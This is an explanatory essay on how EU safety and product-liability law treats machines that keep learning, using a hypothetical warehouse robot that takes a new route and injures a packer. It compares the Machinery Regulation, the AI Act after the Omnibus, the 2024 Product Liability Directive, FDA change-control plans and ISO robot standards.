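The packer needs money for her treatment whether or not anyone deserves blame. In many European countries, statutory accident insurance would pay her regardless of fault, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Strict liability also makes a company pay for harm caused by its defective product, even if the company was not careless. Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his paper, which makes the gap look wider than it is, though he mentions insurance and taxes as ways to share the cost of accidents.

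Compensation resolves only part of the problem of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, and that Matthias had described only one of them, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody chose the passage |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain what happened to those affected | The engineers cannot tell the packer why the robot changed its route |
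| Public accountability | An explanation that the authorities and the public can examine | A safety inspector finds no record of the change |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able to do it | Each company expects the other to check new routes |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the problem is real and can be addressed, but not by a new law or technical tool alone. They want designers to aim for "meaningful human control", which means that a system, including the people and organisations around it, responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. In the warehouse, this could mean showing a supervisor each new route on a map and giving them the time and authority to reject it. That would protect the packer's colleagues better than a payment after the accident.

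People can also accept responsibility without deserving blame. Writing about medical AI, Nyholm, Lang and a co-author recommend that those involved do this voluntarily. For example, a warehouse manager could apologise and move the packing tables. This is a decent response, but the packer cannot count on it because it is voluntary.

### Which rules apply to the robot

The legal answer depends first on the date when the individual robot enters the EU market.

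| Robot enters the market | Safety rules | Liability rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 December 2026 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Product Liability Directive of 1985 |
| 10 December 2026 to 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Product Liability Directive of 2024 |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation of 2023 | Product Liability Directive of 2024 |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation with added requirements for high-risk AI | Product Liability Directive of 2024 |

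Suppose the warehouse robot enters the market in February 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, then applies. It has several rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they were foreseeable at the time of sale.
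- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine generates while it learns.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year.

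If the manufacturer defined the movement space as the main aisles, the robot broke a limit when it drove behind the tables, and the manufacturer failed to meet the requirement. If it defined the space as the whole floor, the robot stayed within it, and the packer's lawyer would have to argue that the new route was a change that could create a hazardous situation. Like the fixed safety filter that engineers put around a changing policy, these rules depend on where somebody draws the limit.

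The records may not help the packer much. They cover only safety software, so they may omit the route planner's decisions. Under the regulation, they serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. Much of the gap in moral accountability therefore remains.

### When an outsider has to check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two cover systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning and perform a safety function, either as separate components or built into a machine. If the system is built in, the outside body has to assess only that system, not the whole machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives examples of AI that affects a machine's safety, such as an anti-collision device or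 a camera system that detects people.

| What learns in the warehouse robot | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| The route planner, while a conventional scanner stops the robot for people | Probably not required |
| The system that detects people, which continues to learn after the sale | Required for that system |
| The system that detects people, which the manufacturer trained and froze before the sale | Disputed |

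The last row is disputed because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, asks whether the term covers only machines that learn after deployment or also those that finished learning beforehand. The first reading is closer to ordinary English, but it would exempt most machine-learning systems now in use, even though a detector that has stopped learning can still miss a person.

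A check of the detector alone would miss the danger created by the new route, because no detector can shorten the robot's braking distance. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 0.75 m to stop, so it will hit a packer who steps out half a metre in front of it. In an open aisle it would probably see her earlier. The route planner could reasonably be left out of the check if the robot reliably stopped for people whatever its route.

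### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a separate rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the data the system learns from next. For example, a robot that is delayed once in an aisle may avoid that aisle afterwards and never collect the data that would correct its estimate of delays there.

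The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, including how it applies to machinery. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. Those for other high-risk uses, such as hiring, were moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

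The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, as well as its rule about feedback from biased outputs. Until these requirements apply, a learning robot has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour.

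Even in 2028, the new requirements may not apply to the route planner. An AI system used only for performance optimisation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The manufacturer could argue that finding faster routes is optimisation, while the packer could cite her ankle injury as evidence of danger. But a system in a machine is high-risk only if the machinery rules also require outside assessment, and they probably don't for the route planner. A surgical robot that learns would be treated differently, because the Omnibus left medical devices directly under the AI Act.

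### Liability for what a robot has learned

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, addresses Matthias's argument more directly than the safety rules do. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The packer has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so being unable to predict the route is not in itself a defence.

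A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. This defence would suit the maker of a robot that was harmless on delivery, but it fails if the defect lies in software, or in a missing safety update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. Matthias ties control to being able to predict what the machine will do, whereas the directive only requires that the manufacturer can send it updates. A manufacturer that cannot foresee every route its robot will take may therefore still have control, because it can close a passage remotely. The courts have not yet had time to decide whether a planner that rewrote itself counts as software within the manufacturer's control.

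The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may exclude this defence. It also looks weak here because engineers have known for decades that learning systems find unwanted shortcuts.

The directive also makes the packer's case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, so it would count heavily against the manufacturer if the robot left its defined movement space. The court may also have to presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the packer shows that a defect is likely.

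Claims normally expire ten years after the product enters the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and according to the introductory text, continuous learning can count as such a modification. The warehouse company would itself be liable as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it back into service.

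### Approving changes before they happen

Continuous learning would be impossible if every learned change required a new safety assessment. The AI Act therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The Omnibus kept this exemption but did not add it to the list of rules that the Commission must carry over to machinery.

The Machinery Regulation has a similar but looser rule. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that make certain new protective measures necessary. This definition fits the warehouse robot badly, because the manufacturer planned for it to learn routes but did not foresee this one, and no person made the change. If planning for the robot to learn counts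 as planning every route it learns, no learned route will ever be a substantial modification.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter version for medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for three things, shown here for an imaginary plan for the warehouse robot:

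| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer wants to make | New routes within the marked aisles, at no more than 1.5 m/s |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | A simulation with people stepping out, then 300 supervised trips |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | Blocked exits and blind corners, with a return to the old route if tests fail |

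The robot could not use the passage behind the tables without a new approval, because that route would fall outside this plan. The main difference from the Machinery Regulation is that a regulator reviews the plan, whereas the maker of a warehouse robot largely decides for itself what it has foreseen. The plan also gives somebody the job of testing each change, which addresses the gap in active responsibility.

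Such a plan depends on good tests. Three hundred trips without incident are far too few to rule out rare injuries, so the speed limit and the marked aisles would have to provide most of the protection. The FDA also has no power over warehouse robots, and no other US agency approves them before sale.

### What the robot standards cover

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show that they comply. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. The revision concentrated on safety functions, cybersecurity and robots that share a space with people, and did not add a procedure for approving what a robot learns after installation. The company that installs the robot assesses a particular application, and that assessment no longer covers the robot's behaviour if it later starts to do something else.

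A wheeled robot without an arm falls mainly under another standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks. This standard has stricter requirements for places where a person has too little room to get out of the way. A narrow passage behind packing tables could easily be such a place, but nobody will apply the stricter requirements there unless they notice that the robot has started using the passage.

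An ISO working group is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance, such as humanoids. It covers stability, not learning, although many of these robots learned to balance in simulation. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks, but a humanoid that loses power in mid-step may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

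EU recognition of a standard may not cover learning either. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards against the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where they do not meet new requirements, including those on AI safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until suitable standards exist, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take the state of science into account to avoid liability.

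### The dispute over the starting date

Manufacturers object that they must comply before anyone has explained how. In *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, trade associations asked the Commission to postpone outside assessment of learning safety systems until at least 24 months after it settles the topic in its guide to the machinery rules. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups also asked for a delay to the cybersecurity rules, including the duty to keep a five-year log of safety software versions. They argued that the rules are unclear, that standards would arrive only in late 2026, and that small firms would bear a disproportionate burden.

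The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both postponements. The Omnibus granted neither, but it let manufacturers use AI Act standards to meet the future requirements for high-risk AI until machinery has its own standards.

Industry has a good point about clarity, since two assessors could disagree about whether a frozen detector needs their approval. But a delay that starts only when the Commission finishes a guide has no fixed end, and it would have applied to the systems that keep robots from hitting people. The Commission could answer much of the objection by defining "self-evolving behaviour" and stating whether it includes frozen policies. Neither position would have helped the packer much, because the dispute is about safety systems and the change in her robot was to its route planner.
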